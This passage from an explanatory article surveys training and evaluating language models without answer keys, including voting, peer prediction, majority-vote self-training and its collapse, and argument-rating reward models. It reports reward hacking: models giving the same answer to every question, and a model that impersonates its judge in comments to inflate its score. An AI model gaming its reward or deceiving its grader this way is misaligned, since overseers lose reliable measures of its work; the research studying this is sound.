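With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide at most about 2.6 effective votes (1 / 0.391). Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' actual performance and the performance expected from independent judges, even with access to the reference answers. Some of the "errors" may be defensible, because people disagreed about many of the items. But a developer who wants to reproduce the majority view of 100 people would still gain little by adding a tenth model.

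### What the labels can never reveal

The textbook example is one case of a general limit, which is easiest to see with numerical answers. Suppose three doctors estimate a patient's risk at 10%, 14% and 18%. If the true risk is 14%, their errors are −4, 0 and +4 points. If it is 10%, their errors are 0, +4 and +8 points. The labels and the differences between the errors are the same in both cases.

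Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, express this in one line. Write expert j's label as the truth f plus an error e_j. For any amount h,

label_j = f + e_j = (f + h) + (e_j − h)

If each label is the truth plus the expert's error, then adding an amount to the truth and subtracting it from every expert's error leaves every label unchanged, even if the amount differs from case to case. Disagreement can therefore show how the experts' errors differ, but never what they have in common. Likewise, reversing the true answers to any set of yes-or-no questions changes which votes are correct, but not the votes themselves. Dawid–Skene reaches a single answer only because its assumptions exclude nearly all of these alternatives.

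Li and Cai then show that the missing information can reverse a developer's best decision. In their example, each case has three features, u, z and v, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 labels each case 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 labels it −2u + z − v. The developer trains a student model that can use u and z but not v. It learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The table compares two possible worlds, using the mean squared error against the truth:

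| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of a student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best mix of labels for training (1 / 2) | 62.5% / 37.5% | 37.5% / 62.5% |

The cases, the labels and the trained students are identical in both worlds. In world 1, training a student on supervisor 1's labels increases the error, so the developer should use those labels directly. In world 2, the student improves on supervisor 1. The best mix also differs between the worlds, and each world's best mix gives a student with an error of 2 in that world but 3 in the other. An equal mix gives an error of 2.25 in both, and Li and Cai prove that no method without correct labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

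### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the most useful

A student inherits only the errors that it can represent. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the student can use a feature u but not a feature v. One supervisor's error is u + v, with a mean square of 2, and another's is 2v, with a mean square of 4. A student trained on the second supervisor inherits none of the error, because it cannot use v to predict when the labels are too high or too low, and the two cases average out. A student trained on the first supervisor learns the u part of the error, even though that supervisor is more accurate.

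A developer who cared only about label accuracy would ignore the second supervisor, since mixing in any of that supervisor's labels makes the combined labels less accurate. Yet training only on the second supervisor's labels produces the best student. Weighting supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by the avoidable part of the student's error.

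How often this matters is unknown. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors had no particular direction but 0.34 when the errors were structured.

Their formulas also assume squared loss and a student that is linear in its labels, meaning that training on a mixture of label sets gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set separately. Fitting a final layer on top of a frozen model can meet this condition, but fine-tuning a whole language model with cross-entropy generally does not. The argument about adding h to the truth applies to any way of training on the labels, because it concerns the labels themselves.

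### How a few anchors close the gap

An *anchor* is an example whose correct answer is known reliably. Anchors can settle a choice between supervisors with far less data than it would take to train a model. For two candidate students that predict a and b,

error of a − error of b = average of a² − average of b² − 2 × average of [truth × (a − b)]

The developer can calculate the first two averages from the predictions alone, and only the last one needs correct answers. In the two-worlds example, the unknown quantity is the average of truth × u, which is +½ in world 1 and −½ in world 2. Across individual cases, truth × u has a standard deviation of 1, so its average over 100 exact anchors has a standard error of 0.1, which is easily small enough to tell the worlds apart.

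In general, choosing the best mix of m supervisors takes at most m − 1 such averages, however many features the student uses. The expected loss from choosing an imperfect mix is inversely proportional to the number of anchors. A developer who trained a student on the anchors alone would have to estimate the effect of every useful feature. Weak supervisors are therefore worth using when anchors are scarce and some mix of them captures most of the truth. With enough anchors, training on the anchors alone is better.

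More supervisors do not always require more anchors. Li and Cai simulated deciding, for each supervisor, whether a student would improve on it. When the unresolved question was the same for every supervisor, about 100 to 110 anchors were enough for anything from 2 to 256 supervisors. When the questions were unrelated, the number rose from 175 to 749.

Anchors can also correct the error in the textbook example. If biopsies settled 20 of the cases in which B and C outvoted A, about 16 would support A. But the evidence has to come from outside the panel. Experts who all learned from the same textbook could correct their slips when adjudicating and still apply the textbook's rule.

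Randomly chosen anchors may miss rare cases. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 random anchors will include nobody who has it. Collecting more unlabelled records would not help, because the missing information is the correct answer for those patients.

### Asking experts what others will answer

Another approach is the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it comes second.

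Suppose a crowd must say whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Everyone starts out thinking that yes and no are equally likely. They also know that 90% of people would say yes if Sydney were the capital, and that 60% would still say yes if it were not, because of a common misconception. Sydney is not the capital, so 60% say yes. People who lean towards yes treat their own opinion as evidence that Sydney is the capital. By Bayes' rule they give this a probability of 60%, and so predict a yes vote of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. People who lean towards no give it a probability of 20% and predict a yes vote of 66%.

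| Answer | Average prediction | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 73% | 60% |
| No | 27% | 40% |

"No" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. The rule works here because every prediction is a blend of 60% and 90%, while the actual yes vote must be one of those two figures. The yes vote is therefore below the average prediction if the answer is no and above it if the answer is yes.

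The rule needs no answer key, but it assumes that people answer honestly and share an accurate picture of how the votes would split under each possible truth. When those assumptions hold, it can correct a shared mistake, which Dawid–Skene cannot. But some people must know about the misconception. If every doctor believes the same textbook, nobody will predict that the profession is being misled. The rule can also favour a fringe view. If 5% of doctors believe in a useless remedy and their colleagues expect only 2% to do so, the rule selects the remedy because its support is higher than predicted.

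Ai and colleagues tested a version of the surprisingly popular rule on language models. They estimated the models' predictions of one another's answers from how often their answers coincided across many questions, rather than asking for the predictions directly. They proved that if models err independently and do at least as well as chance, the rule gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

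A smaller example with two models that are always right and two that guess shows why. When both guessers happen to give the same wrong answer, the vote is tied. The rule then picks the wrong answer because agreement between the guessers is more surprising than agreement between the reliable models, which usually agree. This shows that the rule does badly when models have no shared misconception to correct, but it is weak evidence about the human crowds for which the rule was designed.

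Ai and colleagues improve on majority voting with methods that estimate each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, much as Dawid–Skene does. They used four strong models' answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Majority voting was right on 89.3% of questions, and the best of these methods on 90.4%. The best single model was right on 91.0%, but identifying that model requires knowing the correct answers. On questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, the improvement was larger, from 17.2% to 24.8%, but about three-quarters of the final answers were still wrong.

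### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

*Peer prediction* goes further and turns agreement into a score that can serve as a training reward. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One model answers a question, and a separate predictor model estimates how likely a second model's answer is, before and after reading the first one. The first model's score is

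log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

If reading the first answer raises the predictor's probability for the second from 20% to 50%, the first answer scores log 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers that probability from 20% to 10%, the score is log 0.5, or −0.69. Peer prediction differs from rewarding agreement because an answer can score well by helping the predictor anticipate someone else's mistake. For example, a correct solution to a tricky problem may show where weaker models are likely to go wrong.

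The basic guarantee assumes that all the models share the same expectations about how answers are related. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, meaning no model can gain by lying while the others and the predictor are honest. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher score. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large, diverse pool of models can approximately replace the shared expectations. In both cases, "honest" means a model reports what it believes. If all the models believe the same textbook error, reporting it is honest and can earn a good score.

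To test the method as a training reward, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which they computed without correct answers, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters. The same training hardly changed models that had not first been trained to deceive, so it seems to have restored answers the model could give before the deceptive training, which is much easier than teaching it new ones.

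The choice of predictor is critical. Across several models' answers, the scores' correlation with correctness depended on the size of the predictor or judge:

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor depends more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

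In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive models also scored better when they made up half or more of the group. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, two deceptive models did not outscore the honest ones, and results with three were mixed.

The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, where people can check the answers anyway, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by testing several on a small set of tasks with known answers, so a developer who followed their advice would still need some ground truth.

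## What happens when a model is trained on its own consensus?

A developer with no correct answers and no panel of experts can still ask a model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Rewarding the model for matching that answer, called a majority-vote reward, works surprisingly well at first. But if training goes on long enough, the model usually ends up giving answers that match one another but have little to do with the questions.

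### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) trained models on test questions without using the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses, and TTRL used their most common answer as the label. It then trained the model on 32 of the responses with GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over three mathematics tests and one science test rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly.

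The model can become more accurate than its original majority vote, even though that vote supplies the first labels. The program takes a new vote at every step, so the labels can improve along with the model. After a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on problems from the AMC, another competition, its single responses scored more than 20 points higher than its majority vote had at the start.

The method worked even where the vote was usually wrong. At the start of the AIME run, the voted answer was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose 10 of the 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right answer, and the other 50 each give a different wrong answer. The program wrongly rewards the 10 and wrongly gives nothing to the 4, but it correctly gives nothing to the other 50, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

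The 92% reward accuracy is less reassuring than it seems, because a program that rejected every response would have scored roughly 87%. The untrained model was right only about 13% of the time, so such a program would have been correct on most rewards while teaching the model nothing. In the example, the only rewarded answer is wrong.

Training a model on its own consensus helped less on problems the model was worse at solving. Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Some of that gain may have come from shorter responses rather than better mathematics. On the easiest level, the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model had probably been reaching the limit before it finished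 answering many questions.

### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards are computed only from the model's token probabilities, so unlike a vote, they don't need short final answers that a program can compare. Self-certainty, for example, measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Others reward low entropy or a high probability for the whole response. All of them are based on the assumption that a model is right more often when it is confident.

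He and colleagues trace this idea to older work on classification, including a 2013 method called pseudo-labelling. A classifier labels new photographs with its most probable answer, then trains on those labels as if they were correct. The model gave the earlier photograph probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, so the pseudo-label is "chicken", and one training step raises its probability to 0.78. If the photograph shows a cat, the step has made the model more confident in a wrong label, which it will produce again next time. Researchers call this confirmation bias. The usual defences are to keep some correctly labelled examples in the training set and to use only confident pseudo-labels, but the second fails when the model is confident in a wrong label.

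Pseudo-labelling changes the model only because the vote picks a single answer, which exaggerates a preference the model already has. If the program used the model's full distribution p as a soft label, the gradient would be p − p, which is zero. If it sampled a label from that distribution, the gradient would be zero on average.

### How a small lead grows

He and colleagues analyse majority-vote training with the formula for the best policy under a penalty, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward / β). Responses that match the vote have a reward of 1, and all others have 0. If training reached that optimum after every vote, then each time

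new odds of the majority answer = old odds × exp(1/β)

When β is 1, each full step multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and other answers 25%.

| Full steps | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |
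| 4 | 97% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The right answer starts only five percentage points behind, but it never receives a reward. If it had started ahead by 40% to 35%, the same four steps would have raised it to 97%.

Real training makes a small update after each vote instead of a full step, but the result is similar. He et al. trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses in each vote. On each problem, the same answer was the most common throughout, and its share of the responses rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% after 50 updates.

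The table also assumes that each step measures the penalty from the model produced by the previous step. If training always measured it from the original model, the wrong answer would stop at 64%. But a penalty this strong is unusual. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a weight of 0.001, which would hardly restrain the model.

He et al. prove that the majority answer's share of a model's responses approaches 100% during training if the most common answer to each question never changes. Suppose a model's responses are right 45% of the time on average, and its majority answer is right on 60% of questions. Training would raise its accuracy to 60% and keep it there. The theorem can therefore explain why accuracy rises at first, but not why it later falls, because it assumes that correct majority answers stay correct.

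The researchers also trained a model on 25 single problems, using a confidence reward instead of a vote. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's top answer was right, but it made the model surer of that answer. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Gains, then collapse

On larger datasets, accuracy does fall. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 problems of the DAPO dataset, once with majority votes and once with correct answers. On three competition tests, training on majority votes at first worked as well as training on correct answers, or better. Then the majority-vote model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. Varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of responses per question didn't prevent eventual failure in nearly every setting.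 The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Shafayat and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. The reward then jumped, accuracy collapsed, and the model began writing nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

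Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give two examples from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses received the full reward because every other response to the same question also ended in 0. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, describe a model that simplified a fraction correctly, reached the right answer of 142, and then answered 0.

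These examples suggest that the theorem leaves out how training on one question affects others. It treats each question separately, but all questions share the same parameters, so an update for one changes the answers to others. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to everything. That strategy requires no mathematics and works on questions the model has never seen. In the examples, the model could still do the working but no longer used it.

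Confidence rewards fail in other ways. He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same model and data:

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
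| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log probability of the tokens written | Repetition |

Rewarding the product of a response's token probabilities encourages short responses. If each token has a probability of 90%, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 100 tokens has 0.003%. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but the model can then raise its average by repeating itself, because the next word is almost certain after a phrase has appeared a few times.

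Rahman and colleagues got worse results with self-certainty, which led to collapse in every setting they tried. Majority voting did better, but only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical text in its pretraining, stayed stable with it. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when it was trained on mathematics problems with self-certainty as the reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse under both rewards while its training reward rose.

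He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a quick test of which model to train. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from training with correct answers. The test requires correct answers to check the rewards, although the researchers describe it as needing none.

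### Why errors that cancel can still add up

These collapses seem to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that the errors in majority votes nearly cancel within a single update. But their runs lasted only 26 steps, and the errors from different steps had a small shared component, with an average cosine of 0.03. Over a long run, that can matter a great deal. If each step contributes an error of length 1, and any two errors have a cosine of c, then

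squared length of the sum after n steps = n + n × (n − 1) × c

| Steps | Total error, unrelated steps | Total error, cosine of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 176 |

The shared component makes the total error only about a third longer after 26 steps, but more than five times as long after 1,000. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has measured whether the cosine stays at 0.03, and different studies use steps of different sizes. Still, it shows how a model could improve for dozens of steps while a shared error builds up.

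The useful part of the signal also shrinks, because the model learns nothing from a question under GRPO once all its responses agree. Training then depends more and more on questions where the model's answers still vary, and the vote is less trustworthy on those questions. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a correct answer that comes second also gets no reward, however close the vote.

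Taking more samples doesn't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for a wrong vote. The sampled majority may differ from the model's most likely answer by chance, or the most likely answer may itself be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 45% of the time. A majority vote is then wrong 65% of the time with 15 responses, 84% with 101, and 99.9% with 1,001. If the model were right 55% of the time, the vote would be right at those same rates. Without outside information, the developer can't tell these two cases apart.

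Wrong labels alone don't explain the collapse. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answers and kept the resulting answer key fixed. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of the answers replaced. The remaining correct answers no doubt helped, but a fixed key also can't reward "0" on every question, whereas a vote will once most responses end in 0.

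Several findings remain unexplained. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and trained the model on its own votes. After 100 steps, all the labels were wrong, yet the model's accuracy on two competition tests had improved, so correct labels can't have caused the gain. He et al. cite a study that attributes early gains to learning the expected answer format. The study attributes the later decline to the loss of linking words that the model uses when it is unsure how to continue. He et al. object that this doesn't predict their finding that models with more varied output at the start often collapsed sooner.

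It is also unclear why some models resist collapse. Rahman and colleagues suggest that it depends on whether a model's written reasoning supports its answers, which they used a language model to judge. To test this, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked reasoning for about 43,500 mathematics problems, and it then improved under majority-vote training. It didn't improve when they fine-tuned it on the final solutions to the same problems instead. This is better evidence than a correlation, but training on worked reasoning probably changes more than how well the reasoning supports the answer.

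### Collapse from generated text

Models can also deteriorate without any reward or vote. Suppose a developer trains a language model on text that an earlier model wrote, uses the new model to write more text, and repeats the process. The text becomes more uniform with each round, which researchers call model collapse. For example, a word that makes up 1% of the original text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words. If it is absent, the next model does not learn to produce it, and the word may never come back. Rare facts and phrasings disappear in the same way.

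Training a model on its own generated text and training it on a vote among its own answers fail for different reasons. Training on generated text leaves the model unchanged on average, as does training on soft labels made from its own predictions, but samples can miss some outputs by chance, and these omissions accumulate. Training on a vote pushes the model towards the answers it already gives most often, even when the sample matches its predictions exactly.

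Research that Shafayat and colleagues cite found that developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the original human text and adding generated text to it. A word that one model loses can then return, because every new model is still trained on human text that contains it. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far such findings apply to reinforcement learning, where the model doesn't simply copy its own responses.

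### Which remedies hold up

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, along with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, accuracy on other mathematics tests was also close to its peak. The held-out problems served as anchors only for detecting reward hacking, since the model never trained on them.

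A set this small can reveal a collapse but not a slow decline. If a model is right 40% of the time and answers each of 174 problems once, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. The anchors also need to resemble the questions that matter. All the tests in this study were in mathematics, so it's unclear whether a mathematics set would detect a decline in medicine. Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't add to the gains.

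Small datasets also seem to prevent collapse. When He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems, accuracy held up with 128 or fewer, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, and the model never collapsed on 32 problems but always did on 512. The smaller set also changed the model's output about half as much. Small datasets may explain why Zuo and colleagues' runs on short tests went well. Once the model agrees with itself on all 30 AIME problems, it has nothing left to learn from them, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying questions on which a shortcut increases the reward. But 128 questions are too few to teach a model a whole subject.

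Choosing easier questions lets a model train on more data. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the model's votes were most lopsided, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. The model trained on these problems three times over without collapsing, and did about as well as one trained on the full set with correct answers. This works if the model is usually right when it agrees with itself. Wang and colleagues' method makes more cautious updates when a vote is close, and it matched or beat the best rival method in 24 of 30 comparisons. Neither approach protects against a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin, because both treat a lopsided vote as more reliable.

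Zhang and colleagues' Co-rewarding methods take the labels from a second source. In the first, another model rewords each question, and the vote on one version supplies the label for the other. In the second, the labels come from a "teacher", a copy of the model that changes more slowly. At each step, the new teacher is at least 99% the old teacher, with the rest coming from the model in training. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems (GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems):

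| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Vote on the reworded question | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% | 10.6% |
| Slow teacher's vote | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% | 14.3% |
| Slow teacher's vote on the reworded question | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% | 15.1% |
| Correct answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% | 20.6% |

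The slow teacher helped much more than rewording did. Rewording kept training stable on one dataset, but models still collapsed on the DAPO problems. That isn't surprising, since a model that answers 0 to both versions of a question still earns the full reward. With a slow teacher, that shortcut earns the reward only after the teacher has learned it too.

Training on correct answers still gave the best results on the harder tests. The slow teacher did better on GSM8K, but the untrained model scored only 26% there while solving 71% of the harder MATH-500 problems, so its low score seems to reflect trouble with the answer format more than with school arithmetic. The plotted runs end at around 300 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run with ordinary votes lasted about 1,000. A teacher that follows the model will eventually learn the model's errors, so the method may only postpone collapse.

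Freezing the labels removes that risk. Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the untrained model. Training on them was stable and produced about the same accuracy as training on fresh votes. But Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they stopped updating the teacher, because its labels no longer improved, and Wilson and colleagues found that old votes gave a weaker signal than new ones. When He and colleagues reused the responses as well, making 1,024 updates with one fixed set of responses and votes, the reward reached its maximum but accuracy on three tests fell to zero.

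A check that doesn't depend on agreement should be more reliable, but the evidence so far is preliminary. He et al. tested one on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model judged its own solutions, and its verdicts became the reward. At around step 200, the share of correct rewards fell as the model found wrong solutions that its own checks accepted. That share then recovered, and accuracy kept rising. He et al. classify this as an external reward, although the verdicts came from the same model. The results also depended on the wording of the instructions. A base model learned with only one of two versions, while a model already trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

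Tools provide a more independent check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses tools to check the answers, which can change the result of the vote. A calculator or a program's tests apply the same standard throughout training, however much the model changes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. Tools can supply that evidence for arithmetic and code, but they can't determine whether a chatbot should send a worried patient to hospital.

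## What can training aim at when no answer key will ever exist?

The checks that held up best against drift all came from outside the model, such as a calculator or held-out problems with known answers. Some questions have no such check during training.

Some answers come too late to use in training. The question of whether sea levels will rise by more than 60 centimetres by 2100 has a right answer, but nobody can use it to train a model this decade. A developer could instead score the model on forecasts about events in the next few weeks. A program could also check that the model's long-range forecasts are consistent, for example that it doesn't rate a rise of more than 60 centimetres as more likely than a rise of more than 40.

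Experts may also dispute what would count as an answer. For example, if an AI model behaves well in every test for hidden goals, how likely is it to behave well once people rely on it and stop checking? Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* calls work that people can't easily evaluate with experiments or formal methods "conceptual research". This includes parts of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Even if experts disagree about the conclusion, a developer could train a model on their ratings of individual arguments.

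Some questions may have no single right answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Two residents could agree on every fact about traffic and still disagree, because one cares most about clean air and the other drives a disabled parent to appointments. A developer could reward a model for describing the positions residents hold.

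### Representing the range of reasonable views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should represent people's different values instead of fitting an average preference. It defines three ways for a model to do this. The first, Overton pluralism, is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

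| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Response on car-free streets |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Explains the cases for expanding them, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving things as they are |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that the user specifies | Puts access for people with limited mobility first, if asked to |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, if residents split that way |

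Distributional pluralism has the same target as training on soft labels. Overton pluralism needs a different measure because a single response has to cover several views.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 people in the United States for their views on contested questions. The participants rated how well responses from eight models represented those views, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people who shared a viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average. There were six viewpoints on gun control, so a response that covered two scored 0.33.

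The models averaged 0.39 over 60 questions. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score only to 0.69. On 15 questions that another study had used to measure political slant, the models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted, although this comparison included only seven models. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief.

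Coverage can also serve as a reward. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train small models to list several perspectives on a situation and then summarise them. A separate network matched each perspective to at most one entry in a reference set. The reward combined coverage (the share of reference perspectives that had a match), uniqueness (the share of listed perspectives that were distinct) and a small bonus for following the format. A response that lists four perspectives, two of them nearly identical, and matches three of five references has a coverage of 0.6 and a uniqueness of 0.75. Before this training, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 on a test of coverage when asked for several perspectives. Afterwards, it scored 46.7 without being asked.

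The main objection to this approach is that someone has to decide which views count. In Fu and colleagues' data, the original perspectives came from a language model, and people then reviewed them. The researchers also had a model add perspectives so that every situation had at least five. If people hold only two views on a question, training would still reward a model for finding five.

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A popular medical myth could meet the second condition, and a model might then present it as one respectable view among several. The researchers warn about this false balance and suggest that models state how much support each answer has. Developers could also exclude some answers, but then they would again be the ones deciding which answers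 are acceptable.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks who has to find a view reasonable, and recommends linking views to roles. In a hospital, for example, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate differ on what counts as a valid reason. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark might also miss a viewpoint that is common in India but rare in the United States.

Even when people agree on which population a model should predict, a correct overall prediction can hide errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two rates still correctly predicts 50% overall, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

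### Rewarding good reasoning

A list of views doesn't show which of them has the best arguments. Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that a particular argument for it is bad. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research built its LMCA dataset on this idea. Epoch AI describes it as 560 texts that take a position, mostly on contested subjects such as decision theory and AI safety, with 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which describes an early version, lists seven rating criteria, including whether an argument is correct, how clear it is and whether it attacks something central to the position.

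Emery Cooper, who worked on the dataset, argues that people will want AI to help them understand and plan for AI's risks, and that for many of these tasks there is no practical experiment to learn from. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate arguments about such tasks. It presents this as a step towards reward models for questions without ground truth.

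The answer key for such a reward model would be a few people's opinions. There are 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, so more than half of the arguments must have only one rating. In the early version, Cooper had rated the vast majority of the items, and three colleagues had each rated more than 100 as a check. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn Cooper's standards, including any mistakes in them.

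Consistency is easier to check, but it rules out very little. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening is consistent, and so is one who gives it 10% and 90%.

A more serious worry is that graders may reward reasoning that only looks sound. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with math problems, where they could measure true accuracy. They trained a model on the verdicts of a weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no answer key. After an early peak, the trained model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations became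 more superficial and shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

Stronger judges make fewer of these mistakes but still make some. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two responses changed a small judge's verdict 32% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for much stronger judges.

People also disagree about what good reasoning is. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) considers how to grade a chatbot that changes its position during a conversation. A strict rubric might require the chatbot to cite peer-reviewed evidence for the change, while a looser one might also allow lived experience or moral intuition. The same conversation would then get different rewards depending on the rubric.

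### Having models argue before a judge

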